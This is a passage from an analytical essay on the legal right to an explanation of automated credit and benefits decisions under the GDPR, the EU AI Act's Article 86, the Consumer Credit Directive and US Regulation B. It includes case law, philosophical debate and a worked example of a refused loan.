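Even those figures can be misread, because the overall match between decisions and scores can hide how closely a bank follows low scores. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 200 with low scores and 800 with high ones. The bank refuses 195 of the low scorers and, for other reasons, 300 of the high scorers. It has refused 97.5% of the low scorers, which is the figure that corresponds to the German court's finding. Yet its decisions match the scores in only 695 cases, or about 70%, which looks like independent judgement.

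That figure still doesn't show that the scores caused the refusals, since loan officers might have refused most of the same people without them. To find out, the bank would have to hide the score in a random sample of cases, as in the Dane County trial. Few banks would volunteer to produce evidence that might bring them or their supplier under stricter rules. A written policy of refusing everyone below a certain score would be much easier to use in court.

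Lawyers also disagree less about the principle than about which facts satisfy it. *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a legal guide, says the article does not cover a decision if a person has the power to review the result on its merits and change it, and actually uses that power. An officer who opens every file but rarely departs from a low score could claim to pass this test. But under the SCHUFA reasoning, the score she followed might still be an automated decision.

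### What the explanation must contain

In a later Austrian case, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

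An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. The agency provided nothing further, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done its duty. The customer sued again. An expert appointed by the second court thought she should receive her data, the formula, the value the agency had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also recommended giving her a list of scores calculated under the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check this information.

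In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that people subject to automated decisions have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of its result. The court interpreted the GDPR's requirement to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in light of its purpose, which is to help people use their right to contest an automated decision. They can't do this properly without understanding the reasons for the decision.

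A bare formula does not serve that purpose. Someone who receives an equation with 40 variables may have complete information and still not know which fact to dispute. A description of every step in the calculation fails for the same reason. The judges suggested that a court could accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different, such as "with €500 more income a month, you would have passed".

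The explanation must also describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so in effect it must be faithful. If the agency's real assessment differed from the reassuring score it sent the customer, the agency has to explain the difference. But a true statement about what would have changed the result can still mislead by omission. Martens and colleagues describe this problem in the lender's letter, which mentioned income but not gender.

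A company can't refuse to explain a decision simply by invoking trade secrets. If it believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or expose other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The judges ruled against an Austrian provision that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. This arrangement fits Bovens's sense of accountability, because the customer learns enough to raise a dispute and a forum with power over the company can examine the rest.

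It can also be slow. More than five years passed between the first Austrian court's ruling and the judgment in February 2025, and few people would pursue a dispute over a €10 phone contract for that long. The case then had to go back to Vienna because, as the Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) notes, the judges in Luxembourg interpret EU law but do not decide the dispute.

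### Plans to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package to simplify digital law. The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states shared some of its concerns. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April note, describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition and changes how one exception works.

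That exception covers decisions necessary for a contract. On a strict reading, an automated refusal isn't necessary if a bank employee could have made the decision. A May draft from the Council of the EU (2026) would have clarified that the bank may automate the decision even then, though it should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective systems. Lenders could then rely on the exception more easily, but applicants could still contest the result and ask for a person to step in.

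The May draft would also have let companies refuse requests for information if they could show an abusive intention, such as provoking a refusal to claim compensation. Such a rule should not apply to a borrower who wants an explanation so that she can challenge the refusal of a loan, because she is using the right for the purpose the Court of Justice described.

Governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February. The two must then negotiate, so the present Article 22 remains the law for now.

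### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR's right to an explanation leaves out many decisions in which a person played a real part. Article 86 of the AI Act covers some of them, because it asks only whether the deployer took the decision "on the basis of" an AI system's output. An affected person can use it if:

- the system is high-risk and on the Act's list of sensitive uses, Annex III, but not in the category for critical infrastructure
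- the decision has legal effects or affects her to a similar degree
- she considers that it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights

The deployer must then give the affected person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. EU or national law can restrict this right to an explanation, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

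These limits exclude more cases than they seem to. Software that helps a hospital read X-rays usually counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, not because it is on the Annex III list, so Article 86 does not apply to the woman with the wrong pneumonia diagnosis. The Annex III entry for credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud. If a provider has classified its own system as not high-risk, Article 86 also does not cover the decisions a deployer makes with it.

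Where Article 86 does apply, a benefits office would have to tell the claimant that a system flagged her claim, what the caseworker did with the flag and what the suspension rested on. The GDPR judgments hardly address these points. The wording of Article 86 does not clearly require the office to explain why the system flagged her claim, and the office may not know. Constantino (2025), in *Accountable AI*, reads the oversight duties of providers and deployers together, as do Laux and Ruschemeier. Explanations also require providers and deployers to cooperate, because the deployer owes the claimant an answer but needs the provider's help to say anything useful about the output.

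It is hard to tell when the right begins. Read on its own, Article 86 has applied since August 2026. The 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules in Chapter III of the Act, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. A timeline by the European Parliament's research service, which draws on European Commission data, gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date.

But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is among those postponed. A deployer can argue that no system counts as high-risk until 2 December 2027, so nobody can request an explanation before then. A claimant could reply that the Annex III list is already part of the law. The deployer's argument seems stronger, so people can safely rely on the right only from that date. Even then, the exemption for older systems whose design has not changed may also cover this duty.

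Enforcement may be weak too. The Act does not list Article 86 among the duties that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, although member states can set their own penalties.

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, gives consumers who apply for credit a separate right. If the assessment of their creditworthiness involved automated processing of their data, they can ask for a clear explanation, give their own view and request a review. The assessment does not have to be "based solely on" that processing, so applicants do not have to prove how far the loan officer relied on the score.

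### Specific reasons in American credit law

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give applicants the principal reasons for refusing credit, or to tell them that they can ask for those reasons. The duty is the same whether a person, a model or both made the decision, so it doesn't depend on how much the lender relied on a model. The reasons must name the factors that counted most against the applicant, such as irregular employment or too little income for the amount requested. Saying only that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

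The official commentary on the regulation also covers decisions that combine a score with human judgement. If the score led to the refusal, the reasons given must be factors the system scored. If the applicant passed the scoring stage and an officer then turned her down, the reasons must be factors the officer reviewed. If the score fell into a grey band and the officer refused the loan after further review, the reasons must come from both stages.

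This forces the lender to decide which stage produced the refusal, but the applicant learns little about it. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. The lender can give "length of employment" as a reason even if she can't tell whether five years was too short or the lender had recorded five months by mistake. She also doesn't learn whether the officer checked the score or merely accepted it. However, the notice is cheap to produce, and millions of applicants can receive one without first having to find out that a model was involved.

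### Is an explanation owed at all?

Some philosophers doubt that explanation deserves this priority. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London argues that medicine has always relied on treatments that nobody could fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before researchers worked out how it acts, and plausible theories about disease have supported harmful treatments. He argues that we should ask whether a system has proved accurate for the particular use, and that we should not choose a less accurate one because it is easier to explain.

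In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have an interest in informed self-advocacy, the ability to look after their own interests when institutions make decisions about them. They need to know the rules in order to plan, and how a decision was made in order to correct mistakes and hold someone responsible. Accuracy does not meet this need, because knowing that a system is usually right does not help a wrongly refused borrower correct the mistake.

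London's argument is about medicine, and it is weaker for lending. A hospital can test a treatment by following patients, but a bank can't test its refusals this way, and the people it refused are the ones who want an explanation. Doctors and patients also usually want the same result, while a bank may be willing to refuse some good customers to keep losses low.

Still, his warning about accuracy is persuasive. Suppose an opaque model wrongly refuses 40 creditworthy applicants in every 1,000, and a simpler one that the bank can explain wrongly refuses 60. If nobody can successfully challenge the opaque model, the simpler one leaves fewer creditworthy applicants without loans only if explanations help more than 20 of those 60 get their refusals overturned. Many people never appeal, and those with time, confidence and good records are the most likely to succeed. Vredenburgh could answer that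 people's interest in understanding a decision doesn't depend on how many of them overturn it.

A 2026 article in *Minds and Machines* argues that better outcomes require explanation, so we don't have to choose between the two. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how this can be true. As Constantino recounts, the scheme raised debts against people who could not prove its automated calculation wrong. The calculation spread their annual income evenly over the year. If a letter had explained this in plain words, anyone who had worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six would have seen the mistake at once. Officials could have found it too, but recipients knew facts about their own lives that were missing from the data.

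The argument is strong for errors that the affected person can recognise, but much weaker when a system gives slightly too much weight to a factor across thousands of cases, because nobody could detect that from one letter. Testing, which London demands, is the better remedy for those errors, and a lender can test its system and still explain its decisions.

### One refused loan, explained twice

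Consider a self-employed translator who asks her bank for €12,000 to replace her roof. The bank's model gives her 52 points, and the screen recommends refusal because she needs 60. A loan officer reads the file and refuses. The bank could explain the model alone:

> Your application scored 52 points, and we require 60. We considered your income, existing debts, repayment history and the age of your account. Your average income of €2,100 a month over the past three months lowered the score most. With an average of €2,600 and no other changes, you would have scored 61.

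If this is accurate, it gives her something to work with. She can reply that a client paid a large invoice a week late, and that her income over the whole year averaged €2,700. She would still assume that the model had made the decision, or that an officer had weighed everything carefully and agreed. A fuller explanation would add:

> A loan officer made the final decision and had the authority to approve the loan. She saw the score and the recommendation before she opened your file, and did not record her own view first. The screen did not show her what had lowered the score. She read your bank statements for the past three months, noted that your income was irregular and treated this as a further reason to refuse. Your file also contained statements for the previous nine months, which she did not open. She followed the recommendation because she had seen nothing that contradicted it.

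The translator can now see that the officer counted her irregular income twice, once through the score and once directly, and that the file already contained evidence in her favour.

| What went wrong | Would the model-only version expose it? | Would the fuller version? |
|---|---|---|
| Three months of income gave a false picture | Yes | Yes |
| The officer counted the same fact twice | No | Yes |
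| The officer missed evidence in the file | No | Yes |
| The model underrates self-employed people | No | No |
| Officers are stricter with some groups than others | No | No |

The last two errors can be found only by comparing many files. The fuller records would make it easier to compare officers, if the bank also kept them for approved loans.

The two versions differ most when the officer overrides the system. Suppose the translator had scored 64 and the officer had refused because she distrusted freelance income. An explanation of the model would show that the translator had passed, leaving her as puzzled as the Austrian phone customer. The fuller version would include the officer's objection and show that it went against the recommendation.

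No rule described here clearly entitles the translator to everything in the second letter. An American notice might list only insufficient income and irregular employment. Under the Consumer Credit Directive, she could ask how the automated processing had affected the decision, and Article 86 would support a similar request for decisions that other EU law does not cover. Neither clearly requires the bank to list papers the officer did not open.

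### Cost, reassurance and invented reasons

Suppose the bank refuses 10,000 applications a year and recording the officer's part in each takes two minutes, or about 333 hours in total. If one applicant in twenty asks for the full explanation and each letter takes half an hour, the letters add 250 hours. The total of 583 hours is roughly a third of one employee's working year. If 40 of the 500 people who ask turn out to deserve the loan, each correction takes nearly 15 hours of staff time. That may be reasonable for a mortgage but excessive for a €10 phone contract, where a short list of reasons and an easy way to send new evidence might do more good.

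A detailed letter can also reassure people who ought to complain. The translator may read about the officer's work and conclude that the bank treated her fairly, even though the model marks down every freelancer. The statement that €2,600 a month would have been enough is useful, but it is not a promise, because the bank may change the model or the threshold before she applies again.

The fuller explanation is of little use if the bank writes it only after the applicant complains. By then, the officer may be looking for reasons that support the refusal and may not mention the score's influence. The bank's software could record the order of events without relying on the officer's memory, including when the score appeared, whether she had entered a view before it appeared, and which documents she opened. She would then need to add only a sentence or two about her reasons before the decision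 became final.

Such a log can show that a statement was open on the screen for 40 seconds, but not whether the officer read it. Managers may hesitate to keep a record that could help an applicant sue. Regulators could require the log and examine it themselves in disputed cases, as they already can when a company claims a trade secret. The applicant would receive a letter short enough to read.
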